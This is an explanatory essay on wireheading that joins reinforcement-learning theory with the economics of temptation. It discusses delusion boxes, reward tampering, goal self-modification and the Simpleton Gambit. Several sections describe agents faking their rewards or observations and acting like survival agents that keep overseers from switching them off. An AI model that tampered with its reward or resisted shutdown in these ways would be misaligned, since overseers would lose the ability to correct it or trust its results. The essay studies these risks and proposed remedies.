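# Wireheading as a Temptation for Learning Agents

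## Wireheading, menus and temptation

Wireheading means raising one's own reward by interfering with the process that produces it, instead of achieving what the reward was meant to measure. The idea goes back to experiments on rats in the 1950s and is now discussed mostly in artificial intelligence (AI), where the worry is that a program built to earn reward will find a way to do this. Economists have a theory of temptation, which describes people who would rather not have an option because they know they would take it or would need effort to resist it. Both bodies of ideas are needed to answer whether the chance to wirehead can tempt a learning program in that sense.

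In 1953 the psychologist James Olds went to McGill University to work under Donald Hebb. He meant to study the reticular system, a part of the midbrain that controls sleep, but one of his electrodes missed it. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, reprints Olds's own account. Whenever the rat walked into one corner of a large box, the experimenter gave its brain a mild shock, and the rat kept going back to that corner. By the second day Olds could steer it almost anywhere by rewarding each step with a small shock. He then deprived it of food for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with mash in both arms, where it received a shock halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to run to the place where it got the shock, stopped there, and never went on to the food.

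Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported that rats would press a lever to switch on an electric current in their own brains. The first rat took a few minutes to learn and then pressed about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. Once the current was back on, a single shock given without a press started it pressing again. Rats later pressed as many as 2,000 times an hour for stimulation in some parts of the hypothalamus. Sceptics suggested that the current merely forced a movement, so Olds showed that rats would learn a maze for the stimulation much as hungry rats learn one for food.

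Rats will choose stimulation over food and water, according to *Dopamine and Beyond*, a later review of this research. Retellings in the AI literature describe the rats as forgetting sleep as well as food, but Olds's first rat slept well enough when the lever stopped working. The name "wireheading" came later, through Larry Niven's science fiction.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program, called an agent, learns from reward, has a somewhat similar set-up. In the cycle described by Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, the agent sends an action to its environment at each step, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, usually a number between 0 and 1. The agent's policy is the rule that picks its next action based on everything that has happened so far.

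Training changes the policy. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) applies one simple method to two small language models. The model writes an answer and receives a reward, and the training program subtracts a running average of earlier rewards. If the result is positive, the program makes answers of that kind more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. This calculation does not depend on how the model got the reward, so a reward it arranged for itself has the same effect as an equal reward it earned.

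A utility function is a more general way to write down a goal than a reward. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) use one that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each history of actions and observations. The agent tries to maximize the expected total over time, with later steps usually counting for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total is the first step's utility, plus γ times the second's, plus γ² times the third's, and so on. Learning from reward is the special case in which the utility of a history equals the last reward received.

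Other utility functions refer to the world. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) illustrates the difference with chess. One kind of agent cares about the reward it will observe, while another cares about the position on the board. The two play the same way as long as the reward arrives only for real wins.

### What an agent can tamper with

A sufficiently intelligent agent can get the maximum reward without doing its task. Everitt and Hutter describe a chess agent that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent agent will simply try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one will realise that it can alter its sensors so that they always report the maximum. Formally, a judge issues an inner reward ř, and the agent receives r = d(ř), where the function d represents any change to the signal on the way. If the sensor is accurate,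 d leaves ř unchanged, but after the agent tampers with it, d always returns 1. Interfering with the reward signal in this way needs no elaborate hardware. Majha and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that finds the memory address holding its reward and edits the number.

Rewards often depend on what the sensors show, so an agent can also interfere with its own observations. A cleaning robot that loses points for seeing dirt can avoid the penalty by closing its eyes. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. The extreme case is the delusion box in Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a device that lets an agent rewrite its inputs at will. But if the agent steers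 by the same sensors that determine its reward, faking observations deprives it of information it may need.

An agent may also be able to change its own goals. Everitt, Filan and their co-authors imagine another chess player, this one entering its moves through a text interface. The designers expect it to look for good moves, but it finds that the interface also accepts a command that resets its utility function to 1 for every possible history. Once it uses this command, it rates every position as perfect, including lost ones, and its only remaining concern is that someone might change the function back.

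In their 2016 papers, Everitt and his co-authors use "wireheading" only for agents that subvert the reward or evidence coming from their environment, and they classify changes to the agent's own goals as self-modification. They separate the two because falsifying a sensor corrupts the evidence about a goal but leaves the goal in place, while rewriting the utility function replaces the goal. They therefore caution that their result about a chess agent that declines to rewrite its goal does not show whether the same agent would tamper with the chess program that reports the score.

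Others use the term more loosely. By 2019 Everitt, Hutter and colleagues preferred "reward tampering" as the general term and mentioned "wireheading" as a name for meddling with the program that computes the reward, or with its output. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, had already used "wireheading" for the whole problem of keeping a machine's reward or utility function intact. For convenience, "wireheading" and "tampering" will both mean interference with the reward signal, the observations or the agent's own goals from here on, and a "tampering option" is any available action that does this.

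Even the wide sense of wireheading excludes much bad behaviour. Majha and colleagues cite a well-known case in which an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to circle one spot, repeatedly collecting a stray reward instead of heading for the finish line. The game's scoring worked as written but was a poor measure of racing. Majha and colleagues call this specification gaming and treat it as a separate kind of failure. Africa and Ting instead treat wireheading as a type of reward hacking in which the agent manipulates the measurement itself.

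The border between reward hacking and wireheading is not always clear. Africa and Ting list a robotic gripper as ordinary reward hacking because it placed itself between a camera and an object, so that it seemed to have grasped the object. That looks a lot like faking an observation. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. A better measure would fix the boat race, but no measure is safe from an agent that can tamper with the measuring device. Capping the reward does not seem to help much either. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), an agent wireheaded a signal whose total reward had a provable cap.

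### Choosing from a menu, and choosing the menu

An agent's tampering shows that it picks this option when it is available, but not whether it would have kept the option if it could have chosen beforehand. For example, nobody offered Olds's rats a choice between a box with a lever and a box without one.

Economists' standard example for this kind of question is a choice of lunch. In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) consider a woman who will eat either a vegetarian dish or a hamburger. In the morning, when she is not hungry, she prefers the vegetarian dish, but at lunchtime she will crave the hamburger. In the morning she chooses a restaurant, and so a menu, which is the set of options she will pick from later. If x is the vegetarian dish and y is the hamburger, a vegetarian restaurant offers the menu {x}, a burger bar offers {y}, and an ordinary restaurant offers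 {x, y}.

In textbook decision theory, a menu is worth as much as the best item on it, so adding an item can never make it worse. Someone who prefers x to y should therefore find {x} and {x, y} equally good. Many people would still pick the vegetarian restaurant, and Gul and Pesendorfer's theory allows for that choice. A person has a preference for commitment if she strictly prefers a smaller menu to a larger one that contains it. The hamburger is a temptation if, choosing ahead of time, she strictly prefers the menu without it.

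She may prefer {x} to {x, y} for either of two reasons. Perhaps she expects to give in, in which case the ordinary restaurant, {x, y}, is no better than the burger bar, {y}. Or she expects to eat the vegetarian dish, but with an effort she would rather avoid. Then {x, y} is worse than {x} but better than {y}. Gul and Pesendorfer call this second case self-control.

Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011), in *Temptation*, a survey of these models, point out that a person struggling to limit calories and a person who simply enjoys rich food may order the same meal. They differ in their choice of menu, since the first avoids restaurants that the second is happy to enter.

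The theory's main assumption is set betweenness. If menu A is at least as good as menu B, then the menu that combines them is no better than A and no worse than B. This follows from three ideas: an option the agent does not choose can never make her better off, options differ in how tempting they are, and only the most tempting one on the menu has any effect. If she plans to choose something from A, adding B's items cannot help her and may tempt her more, so the combined menu is at best as good as A. The argument that it is no worse than B is similar.

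Reasonable people can violate this. Gul and Pesendorfer mention that temptations might add up, so that a long menu of desserts is worse than either half of it. Uncertainty can instead make the combined menu better than either part. In the lecture notes *Preference for Commitment*, Dean (2022) gives the example of choosing today between drinks menus of cocoa, lemonade, or both for a date some months off. Anyone unsure of the weather wants both. Economists call this a preference for flexibility, and it can cancel a preference for commitment, since the same person may want both protection from her cravings and room to change her mind.

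### The price of resisting

Gul and Pesendorfer proved that if a person's ranking of menus is complete and consistent, varies continuously, treats gambles in the usual way and satisfies set betweenness, then it follows a simple formula, and any ranking that follows the formula has those properties. The value of a menu A is

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

Here u is the commitment utility. It ranks the options as she would if she could bind herself to one of them, because on a single-item menu the v terms cancel and only u remains. The temptation utility, v, measures how tempting each option is at the moment of choice. When she sits down to eat, she picks the item with the largest u + v. The menu's value is the u of her pick minus the self-control cost, which is the v of the most tempting item minus the v of her pick. This cost is zero if she picks the most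 tempting item and positive otherwise.

With two options, the formula implies that the hamburger tempts her away from the vegetarian dish exactly when u ranks the vegetarian dish higher and v ranks the hamburger higher. She gives in if the difference in v between the two dishes is larger than the difference in u.

Dean's notes give a numerical example of this. Salad has u = 4 and v = 0, fish has u = 2 and v = 1, and a burger has u = 1 and v = 4. A menu of salad alone is worth 4. With the burger added, u + v is 5 for the burger and 4 for the salad, so she eats the burger, and subtracting the burger's v makes the menu worth 5 − 4 = 1. With the fish added instead, u + v is 4 for the salad and 3 for the fish, so she still eats the salad, but subtracting the fish's v makes the menu worth only 4 − 1 = 3. An observer could not detect this loss from what she eats.

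The older and simpler model has no room for resistance. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied people who make a plan and later want to depart from it. In the menu version of his idea, the later self just follows v, and u does nothing except break ties. The earlier self foresees this and judges each menu, by u, according to what the later self will take from it:

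U(A) = max over x in A of u(x), subject to v(x) ≥ v(y) for every y in A

The Strotz model is the limit of Gul and Pesendorfer's as v is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, because the penalty for self-control grows until nobody exercises it. Dean's numbers show how much the two models can differ before that limit.

| Menu | No temptation | Gul and Pesendorfer | Strotz |
|---|---|---|---|
| {salad} | 4, eats salad | 4, eats salad | 4, eats salad |
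| {salad, fish} | 4, eats salad | 3, eats salad | 2, eats fish |
| {salad, burger} | 4, eats salad | 1, eats burger | 1, eats burger |

The two models also respond differently to small changes in temptation. If the burger and the salad are equally tempting, the agent in the Strotz model chooses the salad and the menu is worth 4. If the burger is even slightly more tempting, the value drops to 1. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, a slight increase in the burger's temptation lowers the menu's value only slightly.

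The Strotz and Gul–Pesendorfer models differ on whether removing the burger makes the eater better off. In Strotz's model, her preferences change between morning and noon, so removing the burger pleases one self and thwarts another, and it is hard to say that she has gained as a whole. Gul and Pesendorfer assume that her preferences stay the same all day and include a dislike of having the burger around, so removing it makes her better off without qualification. Behaviour alone will not always distinguish the two models because, as Dean notes, a Strotz eater who expects to feel the craving only half the time will also rank the mixed menu strictly between the other two, without exercising any self-control.

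Both models assume that the morning self can foresee what will happen at lunch. Someone who wrongly believes she will later choose according to u ranks {salad, burger} equal to {salad}, goes to the ordinary restaurant, and orders the burger. Economists call such a person naive. She never shows a preference for commitment, however often she regrets the meal.

### From lunch to tampering

For a learning agent, the ordinary restaurant corresponds to the menu {work, tamper}, where the agent can either do the task or tamper, and the vegetarian restaurant corresponds to {work}. The morning choice might be whether to let an engineer lock the reward register before the job starts. An agent that ranks {work, tamper} above {work} wants the option to tamper and would object to the lock. An agent that ranks the two menus equally is indifferent to the lock. Tampering counts as a temptation only if the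 agent ranks {work} strictly above {work, tamper} and so wants the lock, even if it would have done the work without it. Which learning agents, if any, have this preference?

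## Agents that maximize reward want the tampering option

A reward maximizer ranks futures by the reward it will receive in them, however that reward comes about, so it values a chance to tamper as it would any other source of reward. Ring and Orseau gave the best-known argument for this in their 2011 paper introducing the delusion box.

Their agents are idealized, modeled on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of a reinforcement learner with unlimited computing power. Such an agent treats its environment as a program that takes in actions and puts out observations. It starts with some degree of belief in every possible program and drops those that don't match what it has seen. To choose an action, it considers every future that could follow, weights the utility of each by its probability and adds up the results, assuming that it will keep choosing well. AIXI gives shorter programs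 more weight at the start, but Hibbard (2011) points out in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the argument about the delusion box works for any starting beliefs.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divide the agent's surroundings into an inner environment, which contains the real task, and a box between it and the agent. At each step, the agent's action consists of an ordinary action, which goes to the inner environment, and a program, d, which the box runs on whatever the inner environment sends back. If the inner environment sends the observation oₑ, the agent receives d(oₑ). Until the agent supplies a different program, d passes everything through unchanged.

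The delusion box stands for any real shortcut of this kind, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers the agent's reward. The agent has to learn from experience that the box exists, and even that its actions have two parts. P(DB) is the probability it assigns to being in an environment with a delusion box.

For Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent, utility is simply the reward, which arrives as part of each observation. The agent counts the next m steps equally and can program the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. To see when it will, compare the average reward per step that it expects with and without the box, where r is the average reward it can earn honestly if the box exists:

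With the box: at least P(DB) × 1

Without the box: at most P(DB) × r + (1 − P(DB)) × 1

The comparison favours honest work. The first line counts nothing for the case in which there is no box after all, and the second assumes that honest work would then earn a perfect 1. Even so, the box wins once P(DB) is greater than 1 − P(DB)(1 − r), which rearranges to

P(DB) > 1/(2 − r)

If honest work earns 0.5 on average when the box exists, the threshold is 2/3. It rises to about 91 per cent if honest work earns 0.9, and falls to 50 per cent if it earns nothing. As long as honest work earns less than 1, the threshold is below 1, so the agent doesn't need to be certain of the box to use it. An actual agent would usually switch at a lower probability, because honest work rarely earns a full 1 even when there is no box. If it earned 0.5 whether or not there was a box, for example, the agent would use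 the box as soon as P(DB) passed 1/2.

The result then depends on whether the agent becomes confident enough. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored its environment and that P(DB) is as high as the argument needs. This assumption may fail, because even an ideal learner may never explore. In *AIXIjs*, a thesis about software that runs approximations of AIXI in a web browser, Aslanides (2017) gave one agent a strong initial belief that the squares next to it were traps. The agent expected to lose 5 points a step forever in a trap and only 1 point a step by waiting, so it stayed in its corner for the whole run and never found out that there were no traps. A reward maximizer with a similarly strong belief that touching its own sensors was dangerous would never discover the box.

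Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments look formal but are not complete proofs, and Ring and Orseau themselves call them "arguments". For the reinforcement learner, however, the argument rests almost entirely on the inequality, and exploration is the main point where the argument could fail. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has a stricter rule for self-improvement, rewriting its own code only after proving that the change serves its utility function, but Ring and Orseau remark that this would not stop the agent from using the box.

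### Agents with other aims

Ring and Orseau tried the box on three more agents that plan in the same way but maximize something other than reward. The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal, which can happen only once, and every step of delay halves the value. Whether it has reached the goal is judged only from its observations. Suppose the shortest sequence of observations that passes this test takes three steps, and actually reaching the goal takes ten. Using the box is then worth at least P(DB) × 2⁻³ and reaching the goal is worth at most 2⁻¹⁰, so the agent uses the box once P(DB) exceeds 2⁻⁷, about 0.8 per cent. This threshold is lower when the task takes longer or the test can be passed in fewer steps.

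The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. It learns that it has a box before it learns how the rest of the world works, because "there is a box somewhere in this world" is a more probable hypothesis than any complete description of the world, and a good predictor makes fewer errors before learning a more probable hypothesis. It then programs the box to produce something predictable, such as the same observation over and over, and shuts out the rest of the world, since real observations could only cause it to make mistakes.

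Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It wants to rule out as many candidate environments as possible by some distant date. Since it wrote the box's program, the output teaches it nothing except that there is a box. To find out which of the many worlds with a box it lives in, it has to look at the inner environment. Ring and Orseau make this argument for a version of the agent that already knows the true environment and plans perfectly, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that an agent cannot introduce new knowledge into its environment, because it already knows what it would introduce. He thought knowledge might be the only worthwhile aim that an agent cannot fake in this way, but he was not sure.

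The knowledge-seeker also has a weakness, which Orseau described in the same interview. The 2011 version works only in environments without randomness. In others, it may mistake noise for information and watch an untuned television forever, which could well count as self-delusion. Aslanides reproduced this by placing a tile that emitted random signals next to the agent's starting position. Two agents that sought out improbable observations stayed to watch the tile and stopped exploring. A third, which valued only changes in its own beliefs, ignored the noise and explored normally.

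In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard qualifies the original argument, saying that the knowledge-seeker may prefer the real environment if the programs in the delusion box cannot generate random observations and the agent cannot predict the environment. If the box contained a random number generator, it could act like the untuned television.

Hibbard's other, more practical objection is that knowledge-seeking is a very specialized aim, while people want agents that will do many different things for them. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* presents the agent's independence as a merit, since it needs no teacher and simply explores its world. That independence is a drawback for someone who wants the agent to do a particular task, such as cleaning a kitchen.

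### Survival and the Simpleton Gambit

So far, using the box has carried no risk for the agent. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, so the agent can lose the ability to continue. They compare the reinforcement learner with a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

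The optimal reward-maximizing agent and the optimal survival agent behave identically under two special assumptions. The first is that the agent's program can take only two forms, the original or a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets the box to output 0. The second is that the agent can fake its reward and still receive all the information that the inner environment sends, including the true reward. An intact agent will then set its reward to 1 at every step and a simpleton will get 0, so the reward matches the survival agent's utility function, which is 1 exactly when the code is intact.

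Ring and Orseau conclude more broadly that real reinforcement learners with access to a delusion box may behave like survival agents in reasonable circumstances. The worry is that such an agent would have no further use for its task and would use its abilities to stop anyone from interfering with it. The assumptions are fairly natural if the interference is a shutdown, since switching off a tampering agent would presumably end its fake reward too. The result is weaker for agents that are still learning, because Ring and Orseau only find it reasonable to expect that these agents will come to behave the same way.

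The other agents fit the pattern less well. The goal-seeker generally has to replace what it sees to fake its goal, so it may miss a threat. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might first find a safe place, perhaps by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and use the box there. The prediction-seeker faces a worse dilemma because it has to make prediction errors to learn about dangers. The knowledge-seeker also needs to stay intact, but survival alone does not satisfy it.

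The reinforcement learner values its own code only as a means to reward, as another of Orseau and Ring's thought experiments shows. In a companion paper on agents that can modify themselves, they introduced the Simpleton Gambit to compare how various self-modifying agents would respond. According to the *Simpleton Gambit* entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, the gambit offers the agent a larger reward than it could get in any other way, but the agent must change itself so that it can never again do anything except some default action.

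According to the LessWrong entry, an agent that maximizes utility accepts the gambit because it gives the agent the most utility. For a reward maximizer, this follows directly from its definition, since it cares about losing the ability to act only if it loses reward as a result. A survival agent would refuse, because its utility falls to 0 as soon as its code changes. The two agents behaved alike earlier only because the simpleton received no reward. When the simpleton receives high reward, the reward maximizer is willing to become one.

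The gambit is risky for the agent, because if it accepts an offer that it wrongly believes is genuine, it ends up with very little reward and no way to do anything about it. A careful reward maximizer would therefore want strong evidence before accepting, but it would be cautious only about whether the reward was real.

### A demonstration on a grid

Aslanides built a small world in which an agent could tamper with its reward. In the thesis's standard experiments, an agent moves around a 10 by 10 grid of tiles and walls, looking for a dispenser that gives 100 points three-quarters of the time. The agent loses 1 point for each step. It approximates AIXI by simulating several hundred possible futures before each move, usually looking six steps ahead. For the wireheading demonstration, Aslanides added a blue tile to a similar grid. An agent that steps on it changes its own sensors so that every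 later reward is the largest whole number the programming language can safely handle, about 10¹⁶.

The agent at first explored normally. Once the blue tile came within six steps, it stopped looking for the dispenser and went straight to the tile. After that it had no incentive to do anything useful, because every action was equally rewarding. Aslanides says wireheading is almost by definition the most rational thing for a reward-maximizing agent to do.

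Majha and colleagues extended the demonstration on grids from 7 by 7 to 20 by 20. In one version, the tile changes the rule that converts states of the world into rewards, so that every state earns the maximum. In two others, the reward depends on what the agent observes, and the tile makes it see rewarding squares everywhere, either by replacing the observations or by changing the process that produces them. The agents tampered in each version. They sometimes missed the opportunity because of limited computing power, but tampered consistently once they could plan far enough ahead.

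These demonstrations confirm that approximations of AIXI behave as the theory predicts, but they do not test the assumption about exploration. Majha and colleagues note that the agent knows from the start where everything on the grid is except the dispenser, so it does not have to discover the tampering route. The choice was also easy, because tampering gave a reward of 10¹⁶ and the alternative gave 100.

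### What the agent would pay

A reward maximizer values the menu {work, tamper} more than {work}. Take an agent that plans over 100 steps, can earn 0.5 per step honestly, and is certain it has a delusion box that gives 1 per step. The menu {work} is worth 50 to it, and {work, tamper} is worth 100. It would give up as much as 50 units of reward to keep the tampering option, or spend up to 50 of its 100 steps earning nothing on the way to the box. The agent on the grid did something similar on a small scale when it abandoned its search and lost a point for each step towards the blue tile. A reward maximizer would therefore object to an engineer locking the reward register.

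In Gul and Pesendorfer's terms, tampering could tempt this agent only if its commitment utility, u, ranked honest work higher. For a reward maximizer, u is expected reward, which is higher for tampering. The agent has no competing motive, so it has nothing to resist and incurs no self-control cost.

Under Ring and Orseau's formula, adding the delusion box to an agent's options can never lower their value, because the formula, like textbook decision theory, values a set of options by the best one, judged by what the agent values now. This applies to all four of their agents. Even the knowledge-seeker, which mostly leaves the box alone, would not give up anything to have it removed.

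The reinforcement learner counts only the rewards in the next m steps, and this window moves forward with it, so its preferences can conflict over time. Suppose that the route to the box takes several unrewarded steps and opens just before the present window ends. The agent now counts only the reward it would give up on the way, but when it reaches that point it will also count the rewards beyond and set off. A sophisticated planner would foresee this and prefer to have the route closed in advance, so the route would count as a temptation by the economists' definition. Ring and Orseau's agent is naive, because it assumes that its later choices will follow its present window. The conflict comes from the moving window, so an investment that involved no tampering but had the same timing would cause it too. Discounting future rewards at a constant rate would remove it.

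### The comparison with drugs

Ring and Orseau write that the reinforcement learner's use of the box invites comparison with human drug use. Majha and colleagues similarly describe hedonic drugs as a direct way for people to increase their own reward. Ring and Orseau note that the reinforcement learner, unlike a human drug user, keeps its ability to reason and to receive information from the world. Since its reward is a separate part of what it observes, it can set that part to 1 and let the rest through. It can then use its abilities to protect its supply of reward. Ring and Orseau think that the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker resemble human drug users more closely, because they have to blind themselves to get what they want.

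Reinforcement learners also differ from many drug users in whether they would choose beforehand to remove the option. Many people who take drugs wish they did not, and may ask a friend to lock the supply away. The reinforcement learner has no such wish. It is more like a person who wants only the drug's effect, has no doubts about it and can take it without becoming confused. An observer might see both kinds of people take the drug repeatedly, even though only those who wish they didn't would want it locked away.

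### Ideal agents and trained ones

All these results concern agents defined to maximize reward. Ring and Orseau stipulate that the reinforcement learner's utility is its reward, then work out what follows if it plans perfectly. LessWrong's (2013) entry on the delusion box presents it as an example of what can go wrong when people define an agent carelessly. A designer could define the agent differently. One important choice is whether the agent judges a future in which it has changed by the values it has now or by the values it would have then, as the agents that Everitt and colleagues call hedonistic do.

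Developers seldom define what a system wants. They train it with rewards and see what it does. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, and several co-authors have argued that the danger carries over to trained systems. According to the hosts' summary in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a system trained by reinforcement learning may be unable to tell what the ultimate source of its reward is. During training, the reward signal normally matches what it is supposed to measure, so the system's experience is consistent with either being the source. If the system concludes that the source is the signal, it has a reason to take control of the signal. But this argument applies only to a system that seeks reward, whatever it believes the source to be, and there are reasons to doubt that training produces one.

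## Agents that judge the future by their present goals decline it

A designer can build an agent that judges every future by its present utility function, even futures in which that function has changed. If the agent also foresees the effects of changes to itself, it is a current-utility agent. The chess player's text interface accepts a command that resets its utility function to 1. A current-utility agent compares futures by how many games it will win, so it turns the command down, because a player that likes all positions equally has no reason to look for good moves. An agent that compared futures by how highly it would rate them once it got there would choose the command.

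### Why an agent would keep its goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the informal version of the argument in *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008). He argued that almost all advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification and their measurement of utility from corruption. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he imagined an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. It would then work against everything it used to care about, so a book-loving agent that thinks ahead will guard its goal.

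The talk also covered wireheading. A chess robot probably has a register that counts the games it has won. If its goal is to make that count as large as possible, it can increment the register without playing chess. Omohundro thought the problem disappears if the goal describes what should happen in the world.

He allowed for three exceptions, all of which arise because an agent's utility function is physically stored. An agent whose utility is the total time its stored function equals zero would do best to rewrite the function, though nobody is likely to build such an agent. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its function that it never expects to use. Carl Schulman pointed out the third exception, in which an agent in a conflict might gain by giving itself a desire to take revenge even when doing so harms it, and showing this to its rivals, which would make its threats credible.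 Even in these cases, the agent changes its goal only because the change serves the goal it already has.

Hibbard turned the argument into a proof in 2012. He modelled a policy as a rule that takes the history so far and returns both an action and the policy to use at the next step, so an agent can replace its policy whenever it acts. The agent picks the pair with the highest value. His Proposition 4 states that the agent always picks its current policy as its successor. Suppose that after some history another policy were strictly better. The utility already earned is the same either way, so the other policy would have to do better after at least one possible next observation. But at that point the current policy would choose the best available pair of action and successor, so no other policy could beat it.

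The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that the environment cannot read or change its code, and that it replaces its policy only for a strict improvement. Hibbard found the last assumption reasonable because a change that brings no benefit isn't worth the trouble. But the proof does not address what happens when a harmful change looks exactly as good as no change.

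### Two questions about a changed future

Everitt and colleagues addressed that gap in their 2016 paper on self-modification. In their model, every action combines a move in the world with a choice of the utility function or policy that the agent will use at the next step. The agent can make any change at any time. Real agents could do much less, so a guarantee for this agent also covers weaker ones. They also assume that the utility function and the agent's beliefs about the world do not depend directly on self-modification, so the designer has not simply forbidden it.

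To value a future in which it has changed, an agent must settle which utility function to judge that future by, its present one or the one it will have by then, and which policy it will follow there. Everitt and colleagues describe three agents that settle these questions differently, which they call hedonistic, ignorant and realistic. The realistic agent is the current-utility agent.

Invented numbers for the chess player show how far apart the answers are. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, so a perfect score of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. If the agent plays on, it earns an average of 0.5 per step, for a total of 5. If it resets its utility function, it still makes a good move at that step but plays carelessly afterwards, and its original function would give it only 0.1 per step from then on.

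| Agent | Utility function that judges the future | Policy expected to act | Value of playing on | Value of resetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | The one it has now | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic (current-utility) | The one it has now | The one it will have then | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent resets its utility function to 1 everywhere. This gives a value of 1/(1 − γ) whatever the agent then does in the world, and no policy can have a higher value. Theorem 14 of the paper covers the general case. The agent still resets if it correctly foresees how carelessly it will play afterward, because it won't mind. After the reset, it may care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect scores, or it may not care whether anyone switches it off. Everitt and colleagues do not work out the conditions for each outcome.

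The ignorant agent judges the future by its present goals, but it wrongly predicts that it will go on playing good chess after the reset. By Theorem 15, any two policies that differ only in a self-modification therefore have the same value for it. It is indifferent to resetting and might do so by accident, much as a Mars rover might drive into a rock and damage its own computer. Designers typically build this kind of agent when they treat the agent as separate from its environment, so that its actions can never affect the agent itself. Hibbard's proof applies to the ignorant agent too, which shows how much the proof's conclusion depends on assuming that an agent changes only for a strict gain.

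### Why the current-utility agent keeps playing chess

The realistic agent declines the reset because it foresees that its future self would get full marks for any move and would win fewer games. It judges those lost games by its original utility function, so the reset is worth 1.4 instead of 5.

Theorem 16 makes this general. Let π₁ be the agent's first policy, chosen to be optimal by its first utility function, and let πₜ be whatever policy it has adopted by step t. Q₁(h, a) is the value of taking action a after history h, judged by the first utility function and with the effects of self-modification correctly foreseen. Then for every history h that actually comes about,

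Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

The agent may have changed itself many times by step t, but its choices are still as good by its original standard as those its first policy would have made.

The proof is by induction. The first policy, π₁, is optimal by assumption. Suppose the policy at step t chooses optimally by the first utility function. It also chooses its successor. If a candidate successor would act badly after at least one possible next percept (whatever the environment sends back), the agent could instead make the same move in the world and choose π₁ as the successor. The candidate can do no better than π₁ after any percept, and it does strictly worse after that one. Because the agent gives every percept a nonzero probability, the candidate's expected value is strictly lower and the agent will not choose it. The successor at step t + 1 therefore acts optimally too, and the argument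 repeats.

Hibbard had shown that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Theorem 16 covers all optimal policies, including those that break ties arbitrarily, so the agent no longer needs a rule against pointless changes. It can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster, and the designer doesn't have to write a penalty that rules out bad modifications but allows good ones. Everitt and colleagues say it is nearly tautological that the realistic agent performs well by its first utility function, since that is what it maximizes.

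### Off the path, and with small mistakes

The guarantee holds only on the path the agent actually takes. If the chess player never opens with a rook's pawn, it could adopt a successor that would play terribly after that opening, because the bad play would never affect its results. Everitt and colleagues note that this should never affect what the agent does. It could matter if a malfunction made the move for it.

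The theorem also holds only for an agent that always takes the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies agents that may fall short of the best available value by up to a small amount ε. Discounted to the first step, a loss of δ at step t is only γᵗ⁻¹δ, so the agent may accept it whenever γᵗ⁻¹δ is no more than ε. The loss at step t can therefore be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss reaches the maximum of 10 after about 66 steps, by which time an agent that started out almost perfect may have modified itself into one that achieves nothing.

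This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not expect every such agent to do so badly. They also found other imperfections less dangerous. If an agent optimizes perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs, a slightly wrong utility function or the wrong discount factor, the ability to modify itself does not increase its worst-case loss, and that loss does not grow with time. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, accordingly treats both papers' results as conditional. Its list of open problems includes how to check that a system keeps its standards through repeated revisions.

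### Goals about the world

More importantly for wireheading, Everitt and colleagues caution that Theorem 16 does not cover changes to what the agent perceives. The chess player's first utility function is the reward it receives. Losing interest in reward would be a mistake by that function, so the agent won't reset its goal. But it loses nothing by altering the chess program to report a win at every step. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner also judges the future by its present utility function, and it uses the delusion box because that function is reward. Judging by present goals preserves whatever goal the agent has, so to prevent wireheading, that goal must be about something other than the reward signal.

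Hibbard proposed model-based utility functions for this purpose. The agent infers a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of the model. He took the idea from how he thought about his own dogs. They were out of sight as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged their happiness by what he believed about them. Watching a film that evening would change what he saw but not his view of how the dogs were.

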